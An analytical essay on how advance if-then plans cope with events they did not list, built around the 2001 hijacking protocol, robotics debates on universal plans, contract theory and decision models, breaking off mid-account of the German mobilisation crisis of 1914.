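# If-then plans and the events they did not anticipate

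## What an if-then plan is, and how events can fall outside it

An if-then plan sets out in advance what people will do when they observe a specified sign. Air traffic controllers, army staffs and the operators of nuclear power stations all work from such plans. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now publish them too, promising specific safeguards once a system reaches a specified level of dangerous ability. These plans let people settle the response while they have time to think, rather than invent or negotiate it during an emergency. But somebody has to list the signs beforehand, and no such list covers everything that can happen, for reasons that are partly formal. The question is what happens to the plan, and to the people relying on it, when an event is not on the list.

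A first example is the procedure American agencies had for hijacked airliners on 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the US government, reconstructed that morning almost minute by minute from radar data, recordings and interviews.

### The hijacking protocol

Two organisations shared the work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran civilian air traffic control, and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian military command, had the fighters. They had last handled a hijacking together in 1993. The FAA wrote its guidance on the assumption that the pilot would report the hijacking, either by radio or by setting the transponder (the device that sends an aircraft's identity and altitude to radar) to the code 7500. A request for help then had to climb one chain of command and come down another. *Special Section*, an account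 in the Rutgers Law Review, sets out the steps:

1. The controller told a supervisor, who told the manager of the control centre and a regional operations centre.
2. The regional centre told FAA headquarters in Washington, where duty officers told the "hijack coordinator", a senior security official.
3. Once headquarters had a confirmed hijacking, the coordinator asked the Pentagon's National Military Command Center for an escort aircraft.
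4. The Pentagon centre sought approval from the Office of the Secretary of Defense.
5. With approval in hand, it notified NORAD headquarters in Colorado, which passed the task to its continental region in Florida, which passed it to the sector concerned. For all four aircraft on 11 September that was the Northeast Air Defense Sector in Rome, New York.
6. Word of the chosen squadron went back to the Pentagon and across to the hijack coordinator. Only then could the controllers tracking the aircraft deal directly with the sector.

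The process ended with a fighter flying unseen five miles behind the airliner to follow it, report anything unusual and help with search and rescue if it came down. The protocol made no provision for an intercept. Flight crews had a corresponding rule, which was to get the aircraft on the ground and start negotiating. Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy administrator that day, confirmed this practice at a public hearing of the 9/11 Commission (2004) and said it had worked for years.

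The Commission found that the arrangement rested on three assumptions:

- the hijacked aircraft would be easy to identify and would not try to disappear;
- there would be time to take the problem through both chains of command;
- the hijacking would take the traditional form, and nobody would turn the aircraft into a guided missile.

All three were false that morning. The hijackers switched off the transponders on three aircraft, and the code on the fourth changed twice. From the moment a Boston controller realised that American Airlines Flight 11 was in the hands of hijackers, about 22 minutes remained before it hit the World Trade Center. The Commission's times for the first word to reach the air defenders in Rome, New York, look like this:

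| Flight | First word to the air defenders | Impact | Warning of the hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:37:52 | 8:46:40, North Tower | nine minutes |
| United 175 | 9:03 | 9:03:11, South Tower | none |
| American 77 | 9:34, as a lost aircraft | 9:37:46, Pentagon | none |
| United 93 | 10:07 | 10:03:11, field in Pennsylvania | none |

The sector learned only by chance, during a call about a different flight, that American 77 was missing. Two minutes later it heard about an unidentified aircraft six miles from the White House and had a minute or two to react.

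The military had even those nine minutes only because Boston Center, the control centre handling American 11, breached the protocol. FAA headquarters began to follow the procedure but never contacted the Pentagon to ask for an escort. Boston Center telephoned the military directly instead of going through the chain of command. At the sector, Colonel Robert Marr asked his superior, Major General Larry Arnold, for permission to launch fighters. Arnold told him to go ahead and said they would "get authorities later". The launch order went out at 8:46, as American 11 struck.

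### The order to land

At 9:42 the FAA's national Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, learned from the news that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, on his first day as its national operations manager, ordered every FAA facility to tell every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. The hijacking protocol did not provide for such an order. About 4,500 aircraft soon landed without incident. AIN (2007), an aviation news outlet, gives official counts and estimates from 4,300 to 4,873.

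Sliney's own account makes the order to land seem a smaller step than it sounds. He told the Commission that his staff had already stopped departures at Boston, New York and most of the East Coast, and that the national stop on take-offs was "a natural extension" of those. The order to land came from the advice of supervisors and specialists who were "searching for something more to do". Belger testified that the Command Center took ground-stop decisions every day, though not on that scale. So people improvised the order, but largely from steps they had practised. It worked in the sense that thousands of aircraft landed safely, but three of the four hijacked aircraft had already hit their targets by 9:42, and a passenger revolt ended the flight of United 93.

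A plan for clearing the skies did exist. SCATANA, short for Security Control of Air Traffic and Air Navigation Aids, was written with Soviet bombers in mind. General Ralph Eberhart, NORAD's commander, told the Commission that under SCATANA the military takes control of the airspace and turns off the navigational aids so that enemy bombers cannot use them. Pilots also needed those aids to land. With four to five thousand aircraft in the air, and radars that did not let his people keep them apart, Eberhart thought this would make a bad situation worse. He agreed only to a modified version that left the aids on and the FAA in control. One commissioner put its start at around 11:00, more than an hour after Sliney's order. So although the hijacking protocol did not contain the order to land, SCATANA contained something like it.

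### Triggers, branches and defaults

A *trigger* is an observable sign that a planner has chosen to start a response. In the hijacking protocol, it was the pilot's radio report or the code 7500. The *response* is the action decided in advance, here the request up the chain and then the escort. A trigger and its response form a *branch*. Controllers also had other branches. When American 11 stopped answering, a supervisor told the Boston controller to use the standard procedure for "no radio" aircraft.

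A *default branch* is an instruction for what to do when no listed trigger fits. The hijacking protocol, as the Commission describes it, had none. Instead, people habitually referred decisions upward, which can serve as a default if someone at the top decides. At 9:36 Cleveland Center, which was tracking United 93, asked the Command Center whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to call a nearby military base. The Command Center replied that the decision belonged to people well above them, who were working on it. Nobody at FAA headquarters made the request.

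The FAA changed this within a day. Belger testified that controllers now had to report the slightest deviation from course, radio problem or transponder problem to NORAD immediately. This comes close to a default branch, since controllers call the military whenever anything looks odd. But it did not settle every question. Sliney described a 2004 incident in which an unidentified aircraft approached New York at 16,000 feet. When he reported it, NORAD asked whether he was requesting military intervention, and he did not know whether he was allowed to. By the time he had an answer, several minutes later, the aircraft had passed Manhattan. It was on a photographic flight that nobody had coordinated with the controllers.

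An *unforeseen contingency* is an event that the planner did not describe at all. Suicide hijacking was not one, though people use the term loosely about 11 September. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of its final report, calls the possibility "imaginable, and imagined". In August 1999 FAA analysts listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among their scenarios but judged it unlikely, since it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. NORAD planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashes into the Pentagon, but dropped it early on, partly because it seemed too unrealistic. In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists fly a Learjet full of explosives towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could launch fighters but would need rules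 of engagement from the president, and had no mechanism for getting them. The exercise ended without a clear solution.

The planners left off the list a case that several of them had thought of. Eberhart's defence was that preparing for every threat anyone can postulate would "break the bank", so planners have to pick the likely ones. That is a reasonable defence of any list. But urging planners to be more imaginative is at best a partial remedy, since several of them had imagined this event and the plan still had no branch for it.

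### Four kinds of failure

Plans go wrong in different ways, and the remedy depends on how a plan went wrong. Each kind of failure happened at least once on the morning of 11 September.

- *Missing branch*: people recognise the event as new, and the plan has no response for it. After the second tower was in flames, managers could see that hijackers were using airliners as weapons, and the protocol offered them an escort.
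- *False match*: a trigger fires and people carry out its response, but the response belongs to a different situation. When American 77 vanished from radar and radio, Indianapolis Center took it for a crash and asked the Air Force to look for a downed aircraft that was in fact flying towards Washington.
- *Missed trigger*: the danger arrives by a route that no trigger measures. American 11 gave controllers neither a pilot's report nor the code 7500, and they did not take its silence for a hijacking.
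- *Failed execution*: people recognise the right branch, but they cannot or do not carry out its response. FAA headquarters knew by 9:34 that hijackers had United 93, and it never asked the military for help.

A false match is probably harder to recover from than a missing branch, because the people involved believe they are already doing the right thing. Someone who sees that the plan doesn't cover the situation looks for something else to do, as Sliney's staff did. The Indianapolis controllers had no reason to do so, because losing radio and transponder together normally meant catastrophic failure or a crash, and they reasonably believed American 77 had crashed. It reappeared on their screens at 9:05 as a bare radar echo, east of its last known position, while the managers and the controller responsible were searching to the west and southwest. It flew towards Washington undetected for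 36 minutes. The centre began to doubt the crash only at about 9:20, when it learned that other aircraft had been hijacked.

The rule that crews should cooperate with hijackers was also a false match, and people discovered the error in the same way, through news from outside rather than through anything in the procedure. Passengers on United 93 heard by telephone what had happened in New York, took a vote and attacked the hijackers at 9:57.

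With American 11, the difficulty came earlier, in noticing a hijacking at all. In an interview reported in the 9/11 Commission's notes, Terry Biggio of Boston Center said that the lost radio contact, the lost transponder signal and the change of course were together serious enough for him to alert the regional office. But he doubted that the centre would have called it a hijacking without the threatening voice from the cockpit. Nobody had planned to rely on such a sign, and the controllers heard it by mistake. The hijacker at the controls apparently did not know how to work the radio, and he broadcast to air traffic control what he meant for the passengers.

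Each label describes how an event relates to a particular branch, so one event can have several labels. American 77 was a missed trigger for the hijacking protocol and a false match for the suspected-crash procedure.

### Why failed execution is a separate matter

At 9:49 the Command Center suggested to FAA headquarters that someone should decide about fighters for United 93, and headquarters replied that everybody had just left the room. Headquarters had a confirmed hijacking, and the protocol called for the hijack coordinator to ask the Pentagon for an escort. That step would have failed in the same way if the hijackers had wanted a ransom and passage to another country, so this was not a case of a plan failing because the attack was new.

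Other problems that morning also fell within the plan. The FAA was missing from the first 48 minutes of the Pentagon's emergency conference call because operators had equipment problems and struggled to find secure telephone numbers. At the hearing, Senator Slade Gorton read out a staff finding that most managers at FAA headquarters remembered little or nothing of their role in a hijacking, and that the staff had trouble finding two witnesses who named the same person as hijack coordinator. Belger and a colleague disputed this, at least for the security and air traffic staff. Either way, a drill for an ordinary hijacking would have tested whether managers knew their roles. Such failures are not evidence about events outside the plan's list, and counting them as such makes if-then plans look more brittle than they are.

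Slow notification may not have been the main cause of the loss. Eberhart told the Commission that his fighters could have shot the aircraft down if the FAA had passed on the news as soon as it knew. But Commissioner Jamie Gorelick said at the same hearing that the Commission had "real doubts" whether the military could have intercepted even United 93, the last of the four. The protocol, carried out perfectly, also ended with a fighter five miles behind the airliner and no instruction to stop it. Faster execution would have left more time in which somebody might have improvised a shoot-down, since the protocol did not include one.

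### A strong claim and a weak one

People who say that if-then plans break down when something unexpected happens may be making a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that such plans fail whenever an event falls outside the cases they list. The weak claim is that they handle such events worse than judgement would, unless the design includes a way to deal with them, such as a default branch or a person with the authority to set the plan aside.

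The strong form is a universal claim, so one solid counterexample would refute it. That would be an event off the list in which people followed the plan and it served them well, either by design or by luck, when a response meant for one emergency happens to suit another. Supporting the strong form would take a long run of failures in quite different fields with no exceptions, which is a lot to ask. The Commission judged the hijacking protocol "unsuited in every respect" to what happened, which is about as clear a failure as one finds. Yet some preparation for other events did carry over. Ground stops were routine. NORAD was in the middle of an exercise against a Russian threat, and Eberhart said that because of it the crews were airborne in six to eight minutes, when the standard was 15. Neither is a case of the hijacking plan succeeding off its list, but both are reasons to hesitate before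 accepting the word "whenever".

The weak form is a comparison, so a test of it would ideally take people facing the same unlisted event and let chance decide who holds to a plan and who uses their judgement. Historical cases are less controlled. Boston Center bypassed the chain of command and gave the military nine minutes' warning. Cleveland Center offered to do the same but deferred to the chain, and the military heard about United 93 after it had crashed. Cleveland's deference prevented a warning only because headquarters failed to act, so although the comparison seems to favour judgement, it mixes a badly fitting plan with a badly executed one.

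People who rely on judgement instead of a plan also make mistakes. The 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, an earlier staff statement, describes a hurried defence by officials who had never met or trained for such a situation, and much of what they did was wrong. The sector acted on a mistaken FAA report that American 11 was still in the air and launched fighters from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia to chase it. Boston Center wrongly guessed that Delta 1989 was another hijacking, because it too was a Boeing 767 that had left Boston on a transcontinental flight. Eberhart said that he and his officers worried as much about shooting down the wrong airliner as about failing to stop a hijacked one. If people without a plan do no better than people with an ill-fitting one, that would be evidence against the weak form.

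The claim would also be weakened if plain plans, with no feature for catching events that don't fit, handled unlisted events as well as judgement did. But the "unless" clause can explain away any plan that worked if we may look for the saving feature afterwards, because we will always find some helpful person or rule. For the test to mean much, the feature has to be in the design before the event.

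A case in which no response could have succeeded should not count for or against planning. The sample is also skewed, because governments set up commissions after disasters, while a plan that works for an event it wasn't written for gets only a line in a logbook. Hindsight also makes a missing trigger look like a more obvious omission than it was. Clarke testified that a warning of suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands of threat reports, probably more. Planners would have had to pick it out from all of those to include it on the list.

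## Why a plan cannot list every case

A plan that covered every case would be what game theorists call a *strategy*, which gives the player one action for every situation that could arise, including situations that sensible play would never reach. A patient person could write out a strategy for noughts and crosses. A strategy for chess exists mathematically, but it covers far too many positions for anyone to write down.

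In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage used the proverb "Look before you leap" for deciding in advance what to do in every case, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" for leaving some decisions until later. His theory of rational choice follows the first proverb, but he thought people could apply it only in narrow circumstances. In Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), his son quotes him as writing that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic or play a game of chess on the "look before you leap" principle.

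Savage called the circumstances in which his theory applies *small worlds*. In *Making decisions in large worlds*, the economist Ken Binmore defines a world as small if people can always work through the possibilities before they act, and large if some possibilities cannot be worked through in advance. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains why Savage set this limit. Savage's axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent with one another. To get that consistency, she makes snap judgements about what she would believe after each thing she might learn, then checks and revises them until they fit together. Savage revised his own answers to a puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais when somebody pointed out that they were inconsistent. A person can finish this process only if she can go through everything she might learn beforehand. Savage thought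 it "preposterous" to apply his theory where she can't.

Chess and picnics are hard to plan for different reasons. The rules of chess fix everything that can happen, and Binmore counts any game as a small world "almost by definition", but chess has too many positions to list. No rules limit what can happen at a picnic, so the list of things that might matter has no obvious end. If-then plans face both problems, and the number of cases is the easier one to measure.

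### Counting the cases

Suppose the right response to an emergency depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the radio works and whether the aircraft is on course. Each condition doubles the number of combinations, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, cases. Someone who wrote instructions for one case a minute, day and night, would need about two years to cover them all. With 30 conditions there are more than a billion cases, and at that rate it would take about 2,000 years.

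Robotics researchers argued about this problem in the late 1980s. A classical planning program produced a sequence of steps from a given starting position to a given goal. If something interfered halfway, the sequence no longer worked. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed a planner that took only the goal and worked out a reaction for each situation the robot might meet. The robot would check its surroundings, carry out the matching reaction, and check again. Schoppers illustrated the idea with a robot stacking blocks while a baby knocks them over.

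Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, objected in 1989 that such plans would be impossibly large. His argument is a matter of counting:

1. Take n sensors that each give a yes or a no, and assume that every combination of readings can occur. There are then 2ⁿ situations.
2. Suppose the robot has a single decision to make in each situation, whether to act or not. A universal plan is one yes or no for every situation, so the number of possible plans is 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ.
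3. Suppose the robot stores its plan as a circuit of k simple logic gates. There are 16 types of gate, and each connection can start from any gate or any sensor. At most 16ᵏ × (k + n)²ᵏ⁺¹ different circuits of that size exist.
4. Each circuit encodes one plan. If there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans have no circuit, so k must be large enough for the number of circuits to catch up.

With 20 sensors, the circuit needs about 31,000 gates, and with 40 it needs about 15 billion. Approximation doesn't help much, because even a circuit that only decides whether to act grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Ginsberg concluded that an agent in an uncertain world has to stop and think between observing and acting.

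He also thought the example of the baby supported his side better. A person who keeps finding the first block moved might carry both blocks at once, place the second one first and hope that works, or lock the baby in the bathroom. What she does may depend on whose baby it is. A block-stacking robot would not naturally have sensors for any of these facts.

### Why the list can be shorter than the count

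Ginsberg's argument concerns arbitrary plans, in which the right response in one case gives no clue to the right response in the next, and the plans people use aren't like that. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, pointed out that the same counting argument would prove vision impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. People can see because images have structure, and he expected the link between perception and action to have structure too.

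Twenty yes-or-no conditions produce 1,048,576 possible cases, but a plan may need far fewer branches to cover them. If only three of the conditions affect the response, eight branches cover every case. If the conditions have an order of priority, 20 branches and a default are enough. For example, the first branch might be to evacuate if there is a fire, whatever else is true, and the second to shut the valve if there is a gas leak but no fire. The fire branch alone covers 524,288 cases, and the default covers the one case in which none of the conditions is true.

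Ginsberg's example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a problem with more than 9! (362,880) possible situations. In a day, Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of blocks it can see, and ran it on a problem with 45 blocks and about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Its decision-making circuit has 152 gates.

Blockhead manages this by tracking only a handful of markers, each pointing to a place in the scene. One marker sits on the block to copy next. The program puts a second on a block with the same letter and moves a third to the top of whatever is piled on that block. It moves the top item to the table and repeats until the block it wants is clear. Then it adds the block to the new stack and moves the first marker up by one. It never records what the junk was, so it treats two scenes that differ only in the junk as the same case, which removes nearly all of the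 10⁵⁶ cases.

Ginsberg had a partial answer to this kind of success before Chapman published it. He noted that a universal plan can be tiny if the sensors do the difficult part, and that at the extreme a sensor could report "take action 1 now". Blockhead's visual system can find a block with a given letter in one step, and Chapman admits that it reads the positions of blocks straight from the computer's memory instead of working them out from an image. Some of the work has moved from listing responses to recognising cases. The hijacking protocol of 2001 divided the work in the same way. It could be short because a pilot's report triggered it, and the pilot was supposed to have recognised the hijacking already.

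Grouping has another drawback. It ignores differences between situations, and a plan can't respond to a difference it ignores. What is on top of the block usually doesn't matter, for example, but it does if it is a glass of water. Indianapolis Center relied on this kind of grouping when it mistook American 77's silence for a crash, so keeping the list short means accepting some false matches. Chapman concedes a similar limitation in Pengi, the video-game-playing program that he built with Philip Agre and on which he modelled Blockhead. Pengi can't recognise some kinds of novel situation.

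The two sides ended closer together than the titles of their papers suggest. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, described universal plans as a store of reactions for *classes* of situation, which takes up space but saves time when the robot has to react. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, separated plans meant to cover all situations from plans that store responses for only some. In his original article, he had said that he did not object to plans covering every fairly likely event, or even the "vaguely likely ones". He thought that covering the rest was impractical, and that an agent must either expect to replan for them or accept permanent limits.

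In 1996 Jonsson and Backstrom made the trade-off more exact. Their paper, *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, asked whether a universal plan could be small, fast and certain to reach its goal whenever the goal is reachable. "Small" and "fast" mean that size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They constructed planning problems in which reaching the goal requires solving a notoriously hard kind of logic puzzle. A small, fast universal plan would then be a compact answer key to every puzzle of a given length, and its existence would disprove a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe (that the "polynomial hierarchy" does not collapse). So such plans almost certainly don't exist for all problems, even quite restricted ones. The task becomes trivial if the plan can be either large or slow, since a gigantic table can give instant answers and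 a small program can work out each step when it is needed. This is a worst-case result, and many practical problems are much easier. But if the conjecture holds, no general method can make complete plans both short and quick to use.

Everyone in this dispute took the sensors as given. Ginsberg explicitly assumed that their readings contain enough information to determine the right action, so even his 2ⁿ cases all belong to a small world.

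### When the contract is silent

Economists study incomplete plans in the form of contracts. A contract is an if-then plan between two parties, and it leaves cases out because describing them all costs too much, or because no court could check afterwards which case had occurred. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argue that when the contract doesn't cover a case, the owner of the asset in question decides. They define ownership this way, as holding the *residual rights of control*, meaning every right over the asset that the contract has not assigned to somebody else.

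Even before a surprise occurs, people act differently depending on who holds these rights. Grossman and Hart discuss insurance, where either the company or the sales agent may own the client list. If a question comes up that their contract doesn't settle, the two can bargain, but the owner gets a better deal because they can do as they like with the list if bargaining fails. If the company owns the list, the agent has less reason to spend years keeping clients loyal, since the company can capture much of the benefit. If the agent owns it, the company has less reason to invest in building it up. Neither arrangement gets the best effort from both, so ownership should go to the side whose effort matters more.

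A default branch can work like ownership by naming a person who will choose an action, rather than the action itself. Someone who knows they hold that authority also has a reason to prepare. On 11 September, the residual right to ask for fighters lay, by habit, somewhere above the Command Center. The people watching United 93 did not hold that right, and nobody above them used it.

In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that two parties don't need to describe a future event in their contract if they can foresee how it might affect their payoffs. Suppose a manufacturer will need a component for a machine that nobody has designed yet. Neither the manufacturer nor the supplier can describe the component, but both know that it will be worth 30 to the manufacturer and will cost the supplier either 10 or 20 to make. They can sign a contract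 now that refers only to those numbers. Once the design exists, both will know the cost, and each reports it. The contract sets a price for each report, with penalties or further rounds of offers so that neither side gains by lying. The outcome is as good as if they had described the component at the start.

The result depends on strong conditions. Both sides must foresee the possible payoffs and their probabilities, and must be able to observe the actual payoffs. They must also stick to the procedure when it requires something they would both rather renegotiate, or else satisfy further conditions. In *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Hart and John Moore showed that if the parties can't rule out renegotiation and the environment is complex enough, an elaborate contract may do no better than none.

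An emergency plan can cover causes that nobody has described if its triggers refer to consequences. "If more than 50 people need hospital treatment, call in the off-duty staff" works for a train crash, a poisoning or something entirely new, because the hospital has foreseen the consequence that matters to it, a shortage of staff. But the response makes things worse if the event is unexpected in a way that matters for the response itself, for example if the patients have an illness that the extra staff would catch and spread.

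### Events nobody has thought of

Some events, unlike suicide hijacking, are true unforeseen contingencies, which the planner could not have put on the list. Binmore's example is Isaac Newton, whom nobody would blame for failing to consider that speeds near the speed of light don't simply add up.

Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998) that the usual mathematics of uncertainty has no room for such events. In the usual model, a person has the full list of possible states of the world and doesn't know which is the real one. Dekel and his colleagues set out three conditions that being unaware of an event ought to satisfy:

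- If she is unaware of the event, she doesn't know that it has happened, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know.
- She can never know that she is unaware of that particular event.
- If she is unaware of the event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Each sounds harmless. The usual model adds that a person knows anything that is true in every state on the list.

Suppose a planner is unaware of some event, and let F be the fact that she is unaware of it. By the third condition, she is also unaware of F. By the first condition, she then doesn't know that she doesn't know F. But the second condition makes "she doesn't know F" true in every state, and in the usual model she knows anything that is true in every state, so she does know that she doesn't know F. This contradiction means that a person in the usual model can't be unaware of any event, though she may be very uncertain.

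A planner can write "anything else" at the bottom of her list, since she can know that she may have missed something without knowing what it is. She can't work out the best response to an unknown event as she did for the events she listed, but she can say who will take charge or what to do to gain time.

In "Reverse Bayesianism" (2013), Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø derived a rule for how a person's beliefs change when she discovers new possibilities. From assumptions about how she chooses, they showed that the new possibilities take probability from the old ones in proportion to what each had. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a patient's fever comes from influenza, 30 per cent that it comes from a bacterial infection and 10 per cent that it comes from a drug reaction. If she then learns of a virus she had never heard of and gives it 20 per cent, her old figures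 shrink to 48, 24 and 8, so influenza is still twice as likely as a bacterial infection.

If discovery works like this, a planner can keep her estimates of how likely the listed events are relative to each other, and may often be able to repair the plan by adding a branch. Binmore, by contrast, thinks that when an event occurs whose implications a person never explored, she should think again, and that "anything might happen" to her beliefs after she does. The 9/11 controllers look more like his case. Once they knew what had happened in New York, a silent aircraft, which they had taken as a sign of a fault or a crash, could mean a hijacking. But hijackings were already on their list, and news of others that morning was ordinary evidence for one more, so Karni and Vierø's rule doesn't strictly apply. Either way, the controllers had to change how they interpreted a familiar sign, and adding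 a branch to the end of the procedure would not have done that.

### The case for binding rules

The chance that a list is incomplete favours judgement, but Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a reason to commit to a rule even when the person judging is competent, well informed and well meaning. In one example from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. Once houses are there, however, its best choice is to protect them. People expect this, so they build. The government ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid, even though it made the right decision at every moment.

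A rule against building levees, or a law against building houses, would prevent this if people believed the government would keep to it. Kydland and Prescott therefore favoured rules simple enough that anyone can see when they are broken, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. The exception is sensible, but it brings back the difficulty because somebody has to decide what counts as an emergency.

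Their argument applies when other people, such as homeowners or companies facing a regulator, adjust their behaviour to what they expect the planner to do. It doesn't apply to fires and engine failures. In those cases, a plan has advantages over judgement because it is quicker, it lets many people act together without discussion, and someone wrote it when they weren't frightened.

### When a plan is worth following

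A small model shows how these advantages trade off against the risk of an unlisted event. It needs three numbers:

- q is the probability that the event falls in a listed branch, so that the plan's response suits it.
- g is how much better the plan does than judgement when the event is listed.
- c is how much worse the plan does than judgement when the event is not listed and people follow the plan anyway.

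Compared with using judgement from the start, following the plan gains g with probability q and loses c with probability 1 − q. It is worth following when qg is greater than (1 − q)c, which rearranges to:

q > c / (c + g)

If g is 2 and c is 10, a misfit loses five times what a fit gains, and the plan must fit more than 10/12 of events, or about 83 per cent, to come out ahead. If nine events in ten are on the list, the plan gains 0.8 per event on average. If only eight in ten are, it loses 0.4. The threshold depends only on the ratio of c to g. If a misfit loses as much as a fit gains, the plan needs to be right just over half the time, and if a misfit loses 50 times as much, more than 98 per cent of the time.

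This assumes that people follow the plan to the end whatever they see. Suppose instead that they notice a misfit with probability d and switch to judgement when they do. They then suffer the loss only when they fail to notice, so (1 − d)c replaces c in the formula. With g and c as before, the bar falls quickly:

| Chance of noticing a misfit (d) | Plan worth following when q exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 |
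| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 |

If the chance of noticing a misfit is four in five, a plan that fits only slightly more than half of all events is still worth having. In this model, getting better at noticing misfits can help as much as lengthening the list. The chance of noticing, d, is close to 1 when the plan has no branch for an event, but for the false match at Indianapolis it was close to 0 until news arrived from outside.

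The table is too generous because it leaves out false alarms. People who watch for misfits will sometimes see one that isn't there and drop a plan that would have worked. If they do this in a fraction f of the listed cases, they gain g only in the rest, so (1 − f)g replaces g. With d at 0.8, the bar rises from 0.50 to 0.56 when f is 0.2, and to 0.67 when f is 0.5.

False alarms also affect whether people should be allowed to set the plan aside at all. The permission saves c when they spot a real misfit and loses g when they imagine one, so it is worth giving only if (1 − q)dc is greater than qfg. With d still at 0.8 and 90 per cent of events on the list, this holds as long as false alarms occur in fewer than 44 per cent of listed cases. When 99 per cent are on the list, the limit falls to about 4 per cent. The more complete the list, the rarer false alarms must be to justify the permission,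 because a larger share of people's doubts will be mistaken.

Not all false alarms are honest mistakes. If the plan is a promise to do something hard, the people who made it have a motive to conclude that the present situation is different from the one they had in mind. This is Kydland and Prescott's problem again. A government that may set its rule aside in unforeseen circumstances will claim, once the houses are built, that the circumstances were unforeseen. One remedy is to give the decision to somebody who doesn't gain from the exception, although that person may be slower or know less, which lowers d.

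Another assumption in the model is that people who notice a misfit do as well as if they had never started on the plan. This may be nearly true in a slow emergency, but when the response takes minutes and can't be undone, noticing late is much the same as not noticing. Plan and judgement are also alternatives in the model, whereas in practice using a plan takes judgement. Chapman argued that much of the work of using a plan is working out how its text applies to the situation, and that plans can be short because sensible people fill in the rest.

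The hardest number to estimate is q, the probability that an emergency fits a branch of the plan. A planner would have to list the events she has missed before she could add up their probabilities, but she can count how many past emergencies of the same kind fitted a branch of the plan in force at the time. Binmore does not object to probabilities that people defend by showing that similar ones have worked in similar settings. This method gives a usable figure for house fires or engine failures, where there are thousands of cases, but almost no information about a kind of event that has happened twice or never. If an opponent knows the plan and can choose an event outside it, an estimate based on even a long record will be too high.

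## Germany and Russia in the crisis of 1914

The crisis began on 28 June 1914, when a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary, with German backing, declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia supported Serbia, France was Russia's ally, and within eight days Germany, Russia, France and Britain were all fighting. Turner writes in *Russian mobilization 1914* that the French and Russian general staffs were well aware of the outline of Germany's war plan, and that it strongly influenced what they did.

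In the last days of peace, Tsar Nicholas II asked his generals to mobilise against Austria-Hungary but not Germany, and Kaiser Wilhelm II asked his to fight Russia but not France. The war plans provided only for something larger, and the generals told both monarchs that their requests could not be carried out. Many people have since blamed the plans for the war.

### Men and trains

Continental armies kept only a fraction of their men in uniform in peacetime. Mobilisation meant calling up the reservists and equipping them at their depots. Deployment followed, with trains carrying the completed units to the frontier. Germany's army grew from about 800,000 men to about 3.5 million within two weeks.

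According to Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962), a single German army corps, one of 40, needed 6,010 railway wagons in 140 trains, and another 140 trains for its supplies. Staff officers had to give each train a route, a departure time, stops for coal and water, and somewhere to unload. If they sent one train elsewhere, it would take track that another train needed, and its troops would arrive where nobody had stored food or ammunition for them. The German staff therefore spent each winter preparing a new timetable, which took effect in April.

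The German and Russian plans had gaps at different stages. German reservists reported to the same depots whoever the enemy was, so a change of enemy affected only where the trains took them afterwards. The Tsar's request affected the call-up itself, because it meant summoning only some of the reservists.

### The plan that Germany dropped

Alfred von Schlieffen, who headed the German general staff until 1905, expected to fight France and Russia together. Russia was large and had fewer railways, so it would need longer to mobilise. Germany could use the delay to send most of its army through Belgium, defeat France, and then turn east.

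For years the staff kept a second plan up to date, the Great Eastern Deployment, which sent the main force against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, Schlieffen's successor, cancelled it in 1913. 1914-1918-Online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021) concludes that he in effect prevented Germany from fighting Russia without also fighting France. The decision was defensible, since France was likely to join any war against its ally, and keeping a second plan meant preparing another timetable every winter. Like the American officials who considered suicide hijackings, the German staff had considered a war with Russia alone and left it out of their plans.

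Historians disagree about how fixed the western plan was. From 1999, Terence Zuber argued that there had never been a "Schlieffen Plan" in the usual sense. Schlieffen's memorandum used divisions that Germany did not have, and Zuber read it as an argument for a larger army. Terence Holmes, Robert Foley and others rejected this reading. The dispute is mostly about how the generals meant to win in France, and it does not change the fact that Germany had no current plan to deploy mainly in the east. The deployment plan in effect in August 1914 sent seven armies west and one east.

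### The evening of 1 August

The Kaiser signed the order for general mobilisation at about five in the afternoon, and Moltke left the palace with it. Soon afterwards a telegram came from Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London. Lichnowsky understood Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, to be offering British neutrality and a guarantee of French neutrality if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser was overjoyed, called Moltke back and told him to march the whole army east. According to HistoryNet, Grey had made no such guarantee, and the Germans had misinterpreted his vague words.

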